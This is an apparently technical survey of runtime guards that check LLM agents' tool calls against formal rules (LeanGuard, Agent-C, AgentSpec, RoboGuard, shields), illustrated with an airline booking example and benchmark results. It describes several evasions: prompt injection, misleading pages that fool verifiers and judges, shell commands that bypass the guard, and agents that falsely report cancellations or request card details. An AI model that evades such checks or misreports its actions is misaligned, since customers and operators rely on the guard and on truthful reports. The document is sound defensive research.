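Later, whenever a tool returns free text, the labeler chooses one label from a short list, or none. If the distance tool reports 700 km, for example, the label is "at least 500 km", so the manual's ban on short flights does not apply. Ordinary code makes all the decisions that follow from these events and labels.

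The fixed format prevents the labeler from inventing new kinds of facts, but the labeler can still choose the wrong label. Even a correct label may establish less than the rule requires. For example, `urgent=true` would mean only that the user claimed urgency, and a traveller who only wants a wider seat can claim that too. A perfect labeler would still not be enough if the company wants a manager to confirm the need.

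Anand and colleagues did not report how often the labels were correct. They did replace the labeler with other models and measure how often an agent completed a task correctly in all of three attempts. These are the results for an agent based on Qwen3 in two domains, one of them called Sneaky Sasquatch:

| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 70% | 39% |
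| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on gpt-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
| Five open models without fine-tuning | 2–7% | 35–44% |

In the retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference. In Sneaky Sasquatch, an agent whose shield used a poor labeler did worse than the same agent without a shield, which succeeded in all five attempts on 33% of tasks. These scores combine two kinds of shield error, blocking permitted calls and allowing forbidden ones, so they don't show how often a wrong label led to a violation.

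The fine-tuning data gives a rough idea of how stable the labels are. Anand and colleagues had 160 real examples paraphrased three times each, and gpt-4.1 gave 441 of the 480 paraphrases (about 92%) the same label as the original, although some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

### A certificate for each predicate

Agents that work from screenshots, web pages and scanned documents depend even more on interpretation. If such an agent mistakes a fraudster's page for that of the customer's electricity company, it may pay the fraudster even though the page contains no hidden instruction. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying agents, in which the component that proposes an action cannot also certify the facts that authorise it.

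Each type of action has a list of predicates that must be true before the agent can take it. Before the agent can send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the content must match what the user wanted, and any attachment must be allowed. Restricted verifiers, none of which is a language model, look for evidence that these predicates are true. One parses the page's HTML, another extracts text from the rendered image, and a third reads the accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers.

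When a verifier finds support for a predicate, it issues a certificate that records the value, where it appeared, which verifier found it and when, the confidence level, and how trustworthy the source is. A deterministic gate then allows the action if acceptable certificates cover every predicate. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. Otherwise it blocks the action.

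Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that unsupported text from the model gets an action allowed:

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U} \varepsilon_p$$

Here δ<sub>schema</sub> is the probability that the action's list omits a predicate that matters, and δ<sub>impl</sub> is the probability that the action bypasses the gate. *U* is the set of required predicates that lack support, and ε<sub>p</sub> is the probability that a verifier certifies *p* anyway. The sum is larger than necessary. The smallest ε<sub>p</sub> could replace it, because the gate requires a certificate for every predicate and so lets the action through only if every predicate in *U* is falsely certified.

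The first term may be the largest in practice. When GPT-5.4 listed the predicates for 12 new tools, its list included exact matches for only 46% of the 50 predicates experts had defined, or 88% with looser matching. Automated repair and a final expert review found the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 generated tasks with all three verifiers | 0 of 140 unsafe actions allowed, all 60 legitimate tasks completed |
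| 120 tasks in a real browser | 0 of 85 unsafe actions allowed, 30 of 35 legitimate actions allowed |
| Attacks on the verifiers before four fixes | 15% of 1,500 passed the gate |
| Attacks on the verifiers after the fixes | 0 of 1,700 passed the gate |

These tests found no failures, but at 95% confidence the true failure rates could still be as high as 2.7% for the generated tasks, 4.3% for the browser and 0.22% for the attacks after the fixes. The fixes targeted the attacks in the test, so the last figure is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks succeeded when the attacker could remove or rename the metadata fields that the parser relied on.

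Using several verifiers made a large difference. When the gate used only one, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. Even after the fixes, the accessibility verifier issued false certificates in every trial of four attack types, but the gate blocked those actions because of the other evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed 7,488 recorded tasks. When the agent could issue its own certificates, the gate allowed every unsafe action, the same result as with no defence. With correct certificates, the gate blocked them all, which follows from its design.

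When a language model judged the actions, the results varied greatly with the prompt and the tasks. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of unsafe actions. In another, it allowed none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions but 7 of 30 that were designed to mislead it. The most successful of these had the user name a plausible but untrusted website, as in "pay my bill at edison-billing.com". The judge tended to treat the payment as what the user wanted, while the gate checked the domain against a list.

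### Consent records

Airline agents need the customer's consent before changing a booking, and they often fail to get it. In the airline, retail and telecom tests by Sankar and colleagues, 338 of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped were changes the customer had not confirmed.

Their guard requires a consent record for these changes. The host program first creates a proposal that contains the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the version of the database state and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches that proposal and nobody has revoked or used it. If Mia agrees to cancel R1, the agent can't use her consent to cancel R2, change the refund or cancel R1 again. In the team's separate prompt injection tests, the policy also requires the confirmation to be less than ten minutes old.

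A record like this is strong evidence if Mia presses a button on a screen that the agent doesn't control. But the benchmark has no real customers, so Sankar and colleagues simulated that screen with another language model, which read the proposal, the conversation and the tool results and decided whether the customer had agreed. The record's precise format hid the fact that it was based on a model's interpretation of dialogue, which is much weaker evidence than a button press.

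Some of the resulting records were wrong. One record of an approval left out the customer's payment limit. If Mia says "yes, as long as it's under $100" and the record contains only "yes", the guard will accept a $300 charge that matches the proposal.

How often this happened is unclear. A language model judge flagged 182 executed calls across the two sets of guarded runs, and 71 of these involved disputed consent for an action that had a matching record. The judge was given only the dialogue, so it may have been wrong in some cases. The team's formal proof doesn't resolve these disputes, because it covers whether an unused record exists but not how conversations are turned into records.

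### Facts about a robot's surroundings

A robot has no central database of its surroundings, so it builds its own record from sensor data. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses such a record in RoboGuard, a guard for robots controlled by a language model.

The designer gives RoboGuard general safety rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot moves, a mapping system maintains a graph of regions and objects, whose links show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object from. A second language model turns the rules and the graph into specific constraints in temporal logic. For example, a constraint might forbid the robot from entering a certain region because a person is there. This model doesn't receive the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to make it write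 constraints that allow harm to people.

An ordinary algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the constraints. It returns the plan if the plan complies and a safe alternative if not. RoboGuard was tested in simulation and on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o-based planner. It reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed under attack from 92.3% to below 3%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

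Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. But a second model derives these constraints from a map that may be wrong. If the mapping system labels a person as a chair, the map gives the second model no basis for a constraint that keeps the robot away, and the algorithm will approve a plan to drive there. Hiding the user's prompt doesn't prevent this error or stop someone from giving the cameras misleading input.

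Some facts don't exist yet when a robot plans its task. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in which a drone finds a location and a ground vehicle then drives there. The program that controls execution, rather than the language model, fills in the destination from the drone's recorded result just before the vehicle departs. The program also checks each robot's state and the order of steps.

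When Liu and colleagues gave the planner accurate information about the robots but did not check its actions, over 20% of the actions sent to the robots were invalid, compared with none when they added the check. The check prevents the planner from making up a destination, but if the drone has identified the wrong object, the vehicle will still drive to the wrong place.

### How small errors add up

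Suppose a model grounds one fact for each of 100 calls, each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So a guard that is 99% reliable on each call has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 calls. Most mistakes won't cause harm, though. If the model fails to notice that Leo agreed, the guard blocks a legitimate cancellation. A violation requires the agent to propose a forbidden call, the model to misread the fact in a way that allows the call, and all the other preconditions to hold.

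Suppose that five of the 100 calls are forbidden, that each depends on one reading, and that the model wrongly approves 1% of forbidden calls. The probability that the guard allows at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 0.05$$

This 5% figure depends on the error rate for forbidden calls, which can be much higher than the overall rate. If the model makes one error in 100 readings on average, but always on one of the five forbidden calls, it misreads 20% of the forbidden calls. The probability of at least one violation is then 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. A test of a labeler should therefore report how often the labeler wrongly approves forbidden calls, not just its overall accuracy.

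A model that misunderstands a phrase will probably misunderstand it again in the same or similar text, so asking it several times may not help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a judge that took the majority vote of five GPT-5.4 answers allowed 87.6% of unsafe actions, compared with 85.5% for a judge that used a single structured answer.

The 1% figure doesn't apply when an attacker controls the text. The attacker can try different wordings until the model misreads one, then reuse it. If each wording independently has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 attempts. After that, the error rate on the attacker's messages may be close to 100%.

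The same problem affects a guard that combines several verifiers. If two independent verifiers each wrongly approve 1% of the time, both would do so only 0.01% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked two unprotected verifiers together, using methods that worked on each of them, all 100 attacks got through. Multiplying error rates is justified only if nothing makes the verifiers fail together, and a page written by one attacker can easily make both fail.

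A guard can also keep the model's uncertainty instead of reducing each reading to true or false. *PL-Guard* (2026) feeds the probabilities that a model assigns to "True" and "False" for each predicate into a probabilistic logic program. An airline could use such a probability to send doubtful cases to staff. This works when the ambiguity is unintentional, but a misleading message can make the model confident in a wrong reading.

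### Predicates that need stronger evidence

A model's reading should never be enough to lift a prohibition on a serious action if someone who benefits can influence what the model reads. For the airline agent, this rules out a model's reading as the basis for several predicates:

- **Identity and ownership**, which should come from a login and the reservation record.
- **Consent**, which each affected person should give on a screen outside the agent's control.
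- **Approval of an exception**, such as an urgent business trip, which the responsible manager should record.
- **The recipient and amount of a payment**, which should come from stored account data or a confirmation that shows both.
- **Facts that the airline already stores**, such as the booking time and whether anyone has flown.

Using a model's interpretation to add a restriction is much less risky. If the model flags a chat as a possible attempt to impersonate Mia, the guard can block the refund and transfer the case to staff. A false alarm delays a legitimate refund. If the model misses an impersonator, the login and the other checks still apply.

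Some decisions still require interpretation. No database field records whether a photo of a suitcase shows real damage, and a customer could submit a fake photo. The airline could let a model approve small claims, limit the total each verified customer can receive this way, and send larger claims to an employee. The guard can enforce the limit using payment records, so even a customer who fools the model every time can't get more than that amount without an employee's approval.

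## Checking each tool call before it runs

Once a guard has its rules and facts, judging a call takes a fraction of a second. The order of the steps matters more than their speed, because a guard that doesn't record what it has just allowed may allow it twice. For Mia's request to cancel R1, the guard works through seven steps:

1. The host program intercepts the request `cancel(Mia, R1)` and passes it to the guard instead of the airline's function.
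2. The guard validates the arguments. The tool must exist, and every required argument must be present and have the right type.
3. It reads the state that the rules depend on, such as R1's owner, booking time and flight records.
4. It evaluates the rules over that state and the trace.
5. It allows or blocks the call. After a block, the airline's function never runs, and the agent receives a message.
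6. Before an allowed call runs, the guard records that it is dispatching it.
7. Afterwards, the guard records the outcome as a success, a failure or unknown.

The record in step 6 deals with the lost booking reply. It already contains the dispatch of `book(Mia, f)` when the agent tries again, so the guard can block the second booking without knowing whether the first one worked. In the protocol that Sankar and colleagues designed for LeanGuard, a call with an unknown outcome stays in the record, along with any quota it used, and the guard doesn't retry it automatically. This protects Mia from paying twice, but she may have to wait while someone finds out whether R4 exists. The same record would prevent the double refund from two chats if both guards share it and only one can write to it at a time.

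Step 2 checks only whether a call is well formed. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this kind of check on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. A valid command can still delete every booking, so permission needs a separate check.

### Complete mediation

The guard can protect R2 only if every consequential action passes through it, which is called complete mediation. The airline's agent could get around even a flawless check on `cancel` if it had a second tool that edits reservations, a script with its own database password, or a helper agent with unguarded tools.

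Intercepting a call isn't enough if the guard can't work out what the call does. Suppose the agent also has a general tool for running shell commands and can read the database password. It could then propose this:

```
execute_command("psql -c \"UPDATE reservations
                 SET active = false WHERE id = 'R2'\"")
```

The guard intercepts the call but receives only a string of text. The agent could also put the same update into a script called `cleanup.sh` and run it an hour later.

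One response is to search the text for dangerous patterns. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a check that looks for `os.system("rm")` in Python code, where `rm` is the command that deletes files. Such a search misses equivalent code written differently. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the checks, some of the checks recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples.

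LeanGuard instead blocks any call whose effect it can't determine. For DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues reviewed contracts for 199 tools. Each contract states which arguments a tool takes and what the call would read or change. In the guarded runs, they counted 5,792 blocked calls whose effects LeanGuard could not determine from the contracts. Almost half were general shell commands. Another 835 were stock orders without a price, so the guard had no fixed amount to compare with a budget.

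An engineer can also run the shell on a separate machine with no airline passwords and no network access, so that no command the agent runs there can reach a reservation. The guard then needs to check only the tools that connect that machine to the outside world.

### One airline rule in three languages

Guards differ in how their rules are written, and some of the differences affect safety. To illustrate, a shortened version of the cancellation rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and an earlier call to `check_flown` showed that nobody had flown.

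AgentSpec, the language that Wang and colleagues designed, describes violations. Each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and a response:

```
rule @cancel_too_late
trigger cancel
check   !booked_within_24h
enforce stop
end

rule @cancel_unchecked
trigger cancel
check   !found_none_flown
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each predicate is a Python function that can inspect the user's request and the agent's steps so far. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user to decide, ask the language model to reconsider, or run a fixed action.

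The airline's rule needs two AgentSpec rules because a rule fires only when all its predicates are true. A single rule with both predicates would stop only cancellations that broke both conditions. The agent had checked that nobody had flown on R2, so the combined rule would let it cancel R2 after 30 hours.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, describes what the trace must contain:

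```
before(
  cancel(user=u, reservation=r), True,
  f:check_flown(reservation=q),
  q == r && output(f) == "none flown" &&
  state(booked_within_24h(r)) == true
)
```

Before any call to `cancel`, the agent must have called `check_flown` on the same reservation and received the required answer. `True` means the rule applies to every cancellation. `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call, whereas `state(...)` reads the tool's data when the agent proposes to cancel. In the example where Mia boards between the check and the cancellation, `output(f)` would still be "none flown". A rule author who wants the current answer would need to use `state` for that condition too.

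In LeanGuard, rules are definitions in the proof language Lean. In shorthand, the policy would be:

```
permit       cancel(u, r)
requirement  booked_within_24h(r)
requirement  ONCE[last 30 minutes]
               check_flown(r) found "none flown"
```

`ONCE` means that a matching event occurred earlier, here within a time limit that the author chooses. With a 30-minute limit, the check at 15:00 no longer supports a cancellation at 16:31. `PREVIOUS` refers to the most recent relevant event, such as the agent's last lookup of this reservation. `SINCE` requires a condition to have held continuously after some event, such as Mia staying logged in since she confirmed.

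| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that no rule covers | runs | runs | does not run |
| Time of the check | before the action | while the model generates the call | before the action |
| Rules about later calls | none, but a rule can fire when the agent finishes | yes, with `after` | none |
| After a violation | the response in the rule | the model generates another call | a refusal, with or without an explanation |

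The top row matters most when the policy is incomplete. If the airline adds a tool that moves passengers to another flight and nobody writes a rule for it, AgentSpec and Agent-C let the agent use it freely, while LeanGuard blocks it until someone adds a permit.

### How Agent-C checks a call during generation

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then decides whether they are compatible. If τ is the trace with the new call and Ψ stands for the rules, the call may run only if

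$$\tau \land \Psi \ \text{ is satisfiable,}$$

which means that at least one continuation of the trace would follow all the rules. If the solver doesn't confirm this within its time limit, Agent-C discards the call.

For a `before` rule, the formula tests whether the required call has already happened. An `after` rule, such as "after `cancel`, call `refund`", stays satisfiable as long as the agent can still call `refund`. If the agent tries to finish without doing so, the solver finds the missing call and the session ends with an error. But Agent-C can't force the agent to make the call, which is the usual limit on enforcing liveness.

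With an open model, Agent-C can access the probability of each possible next word fragment, so it can discard a bad call, return to where the call began, and generate a different one. Commercial services don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. In the airline domain, returning to the start of the bad call cut the average number of discarded fragments from 498 to 23 per run.

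Kamath and colleagues proved that if the trace follows the rules, adding a tool call returned by their procedure will not break them. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but the airline's gate scanners do change it.

### Results for AgentSpec and Agent-C

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that received 750 instructions to write risky programs. By their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two categories, which had 58 attempts in total, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let about one in six run because they judged them harmless. The rules did worst on programs that leak information through side effects such as timing,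 flagging 3 of 25.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system using the rules obeyed the law in every run of eight traffic scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average for the coding agent and the robot.

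The researchers based the coding rules on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so these results don't show how well a policy covers risks that its author didn't expect. In a separate test, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of the generated rules were crude, such as one that stopped the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant.

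Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. For each domain, they also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation. In the next table, "success" means the agent completed an ordinary task without breaking a rule, and "harm" means it carried out a forbidden request.

| Model and domain | Followed all rules, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, Agent-C | Harm, no guard |
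|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 6% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed all the rules and none did harm. The theorem implies the perfect score for following rules. The harm score is more informative because it uses a separate, hand-written list of malicious actions for each task. The gains in success come partly from the definition of success, which excludes tasks completed by breaking a rule. Some gains are also small, such as Claude's in the airline domain, which is less than one task out of 50.

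Kamath and colleagues also wrote the policies in AgentSpec. With those rules, Qwen3-32B followed the whole airline policy in 79% of tasks. It completed 38.7% of tasks, compared with 35.8% under Agent-C. AgentSpec failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a set of Agent-C rules for the retail domain, and the small model Qwen3-8B got the same scores with them as with hand-written rules. Kamath and colleagues describe both the hand-written and generated rules for one tool, `get_user_details`, as correct, but only the hand-written rule requires the user ID in the call to match the customer who logged in. The generated rule accepts any user ID once someone has logged in, so by itself it would let one customer open another's profile. The matching scores therefore don't show that the two sets of rules forbid the same things.

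### LeanGuard's admission rule and its proof

LeanGuard bases each decision on a context *c*, which consists of the proposed call, facts from the live backend and the history of earlier events. It allows the call under the following condition, where *p*, *r* and *f* range over the permits, requirements and forbids that apply:

$$D(c)=\text{allow} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\;\land\;\mathrm{ErrorFree}(c)$$

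This is Sankar and colleagues' deny-by-default rule, with the added condition that no relevant check may end in an error. For `cancel(Mia, R2)`, the permit applies but the 24-hour requirement fails, so LeanGuard blocks the call. A broader permit wouldn't change that, because permits can't override requirements.

The added condition makes the guard fail-closed. If the flight records are unavailable, the requirement "not `flown(r)`" produces an error and the guard blocks the call. Under the closed-world assumption, the guard would treat `flown(r)` as false and allow the call.

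The code that evaluates the formula could contain a bug, for example in how it counts a time window. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of their rules a second time, using LeanLTL, a library for reasoning about sequences of events. They proved that, for every policy and every history, the code allows a call exactly when the second definition does. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a proof before each call.

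The theorem covers only the code's decision. To guarantee that the agent can't make a forbidden change in the airline's database, the backend data must also be accurate and every tool call must go through the check.

### The cost in customer service tasks

On τ²-bench, unguarded agents made forbidden changes in 2.0% of episodes, and agents with LeanGuard made none. Sankar and colleagues also tested two other guards on the same tasks. Agents made forbidden changes in 1.6% of episodes with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to judge each call, and in 2.6% with Progent, which limits tools and their arguments and relied on a language model in this test. Neither rate differed significantly from the unguarded rate. Most of the violations that got through depended on the current state or on earlier calls, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer.

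The effect on completed tasks varied by domain. The table shows success rates for all five Qwen models together:

| Domain | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss was statistically significant with a bare refusal but not with feedback, which tells the agent which rule its call broke and gives a hint about what to do. Nearly all of the loss was in retail, where it is probably real. When the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter model four times on a smaller set of tasks, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One cause may be a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls. Reddy and colleagues also found that the retail tools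 check many rules themselves, which leaves less for a guard to prevent.

### Prompt injection and harm in the reply

DTap's direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's message, while its indirect attacks put it in data the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard in a read-only deployment, where agents could look up the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything.

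| | No guard | LeanGuard, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

These figures are weak evidence of how LeanGuard would perform with a realistic policy, because an agent that can't change anything can't move money for an attacker or a customer. Legitimate success fell to zero in travel, finance and law. In the medical domain, the guard refused to register patients, which blocked almost all later work. Telecom is the most encouraging case because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. Its legitimate success stayed at 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A fairer test would let agents make the changes that customers ask for and measure how many attacks use the same permissions.

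Another limit is that agents can do harm through what they write, as they did in all 289 attacks that still worked. They misreported bills, asked for passport or card details under a pretext, and gave manipulated diagnoses. LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything in any of these attacks, and no call at all in 158 of them. Sankar and colleagues separately examined attacks in customer service and travel that were judged only by the text of the reply. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of those attacks from 41.0% to 30.2%.

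The airline's agent could do similar damage without calling a tool, by telling Mia that it has cancelled R2 when the guard blocked the call. She would then miss her flight. Hong and colleagues recommend fixed response templates, which would help here because the host program can write the confirmation from the recorded outcome. However, templates can't cover everything a customer might ask.

### What happens after a block

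A blocked call can leave the agent stuck. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested guarded agents based on GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B on τ-bench. The guards intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time in simpler tasks and almost never in complex retail tasks.

Explaining why a call was blocked helps somewhat. With LeanGuard's feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated the same forbidden call less often. After a block, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5% with a bare refusal. Recovery rates varied widely by model. With feedback, the smallest model recovered 5 of 276 blocked actions, while the 4-billion-parameter model recovered 12 of 42.

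Feedback is dangerous if the agent can satisfy the rule by writing something, as with the invented urgent need for business class. LeanGuard avoids this problem by taking its facts from the backend. If Mia's agent learns that R2 is too old to cancel, it can explain this to her or transfer her to staff, but it can't change the booking time.

Low recovery rates also don't mean that the guard blocked legitimate requests. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench by what the agent should have done instead:

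| What was needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own list | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different arguments | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Sankar and colleagues built a program that takes a call refused because of its arguments and searches for a similar one the policy would allow. It tries up to 32 changes and returns a changed call only if Lean has checked a proof that the policy permits it. The program repaired 88 of the 252 calls refused for this reason and took a median of two milliseconds per refusal. Most repairs changed the call to send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiments, so no agent received a repair, and the effect of repairs on task success is unknown.

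The proof shows only that the policy allows the new call, which may not be what the customer wants. For example, changing `cancel(Mia, R2)` to `cancel(Mia, R1)` would satisfy the airline's rules but cancel the wrong trip. The system therefore also needs rules for which changes preserve the customer's intention. Changing the reservation number should never count as a repair, and changing where money goes should require a new confirmation.

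### Why a language model should not make the decision

Instead of using formal rules, a company could ask a second language model whether each call follows the policy. Nguyen's *VerAct* compared such an approach with a design in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them. Performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problem and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the symbolic design succeeded 80.1% of the time with no violations, while guardrails based on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

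The airline's 24-hour rule requires this kind of reasoning about times. Kamath and colleagues saw other failures with DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter judge. It let an agent cancel another customer's reservation. It also blocked so many legitimate calls in the retail domain that Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 25.5% to 9.6%.

Ordinary code is a better choice than a model judge for this rule, even though stronger models make fewer mistakes with dates and sums, and a current one would probably get Mia's 30 hours right almost every time. The code subtracts one time from another with very little computation, gives the same answer however Mia phrases her request, and can be proved correct. A model judge reads some of the same text as the agent, so a message that misleads one may mislead the other.

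A judge is more useful for rules that nobody has managed to formalize, such as a ban on invented information. It can also reveal gaps in a policy. In a study by Sankar and colleagues, the judge flagged 182 executed calls. Of these, 37 depended on facts that the judge didn't have access to, such as whether a customer's phone was abroad. But 23 involved transferring customers to staff, which the formal policy didn't regulate. Someone maintaining the airline's rules could review such flags weekly and turn the recurring ones into requirements.

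If the judge also acts while the agent is working, it should only be able to add restrictions, like any other model that interprets text for the guard. For example, the airline can have the judge read outgoing messages, hold back any that promise compensation or ask for card details, and send those to an employee.

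## Looking ahead with shields and verified plans

A guard that judges each call separately can allow a sequence of calls that does damage, even if each call is harmless by itself. Suppose Mia wants to move from R1 to a later flight, and the airline requires customers who are switching flights to hold a booking when ticket sales close. The agent proposes `cancel(Mia, R1)` first. Mia owns R1, nobody has flown, and she booked it 19 hours ago, so all three preconditions hold and the guard allows the call. Before the agent can book the later flight, someone else buys the last seat. Sales then close while Mia has no booking, which breaks the airline's rule.

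The airline permits both steps, and they would have been safe in the opposite order. Agent-C's solver would also have allowed the cancellation, because the rules are still followed in one possible continuation, where the seat stays free and the agent books it in time. Mia needs the agent to be able to follow the rule whatever other customers do.

### The rebooking as a game

Computer scientists treat this kind of problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which is everything the agent doesn't control. Here, that means the other customers and the closing of sales. Four states describe what Mia holds: `old` (only R1), `both`, `new` (only the later flight) and `none`.

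In each round, the agent makes one call or does nothing. The environment then determines whether a booking succeeds or the flight turns out to be full, and whether sales close. The agent loses if sales close while Mia is in `none`. A state is safe if the agent can avoid losing from there against every possible behaviour of the environment. The safe states can be found by working backwards from the loss:

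1. Mark `none` as losing, because sales can close before any new booking goes through.
2. Look for other states in which everything the agent can do leads to a losing state. There aren't any, because in `old`, `both` and `new` the agent can do nothing and Mia keeps what she has.
3. Stop, since the last step added nothing. The safe region is `old`, `both` and `new`.
4. Block every call that leads from the safe region to `none`.

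| State | Call | Next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old` | book the later flight | `both`, or `old` if the flight is full | allow |
| `old` | cancel R1 | `none` | block |
| `both` | cancel R1 | `new` | allow |
| `both` | cancel the later flight | `old` | allow |
| `new` | cancel the later flight | `none` | block |

The same procedure works for larger games. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> contain the states in which the agent has already lost. Each round then adds the states from which the environment can force a loss:

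$$L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{\text{agent's turn, every move leads into } L_i\} \cup \{\text{environment's turn, some move leads into } L_i\}$$

When nothing new appears, the result is the environment's attractor. Outside it, the agent always has a move that stays outside, and the environment has no move that leads in. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the running time as proportional to the number of moves in the game.

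In this small example, looking ahead adds just one precondition: a customer switching flights may cancel a booking only while holding another for the trip. An experienced author could have written that directly. The computation is more useful when many rules interact and nobody can see all the consequences.

The solution also works only if Mia can hold two bookings at once. If the airline forbids this, the guard must block the new booking as well, so the agent can never leave `old`. Mia keeps her ticket but can't change her flight. The airline would then need a tool that exchanges one booking for the other in a single database transaction.

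If the agent stays in `both` past 20:00, R1 will be more than 24 hours old and the agent may no longer cancel it, so Mia will pay for two trips. The rule about closing time doesn't prevent this, because she holds a booking throughout. The airline also needs an obligation, such as "after booking the new flight, cancel the old one".

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. The shield monitors a design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when a critical property would otherwise fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some actions are too dangerous to try. A car heading for a cliff, for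 example, has to brake long before the edge, while it can still stop.

A shield of this kind is built from two descriptions. The specification is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that reads observations and actions and enters an error state when a rule is broken. The environment abstraction is a coarse model of how the environment can respond, and it must allow everything that the real environment can do. It doesn't need probabilities or rewards. Combining the two gives a safety game, and an algorithm computes its winning region *W*, the set of states from which the agent can always avoid an error. In game state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield allows action *a* exactly when

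$$\delta(g, l, a) \in W$$

where δ gives the next state of the game.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If it opens at 93 litres, up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again, which would bring the tank to 99. At 94 litres the tank could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 could drain away before the valve may reopen. Neither limit is written in the specification. Both come from solving a game with 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

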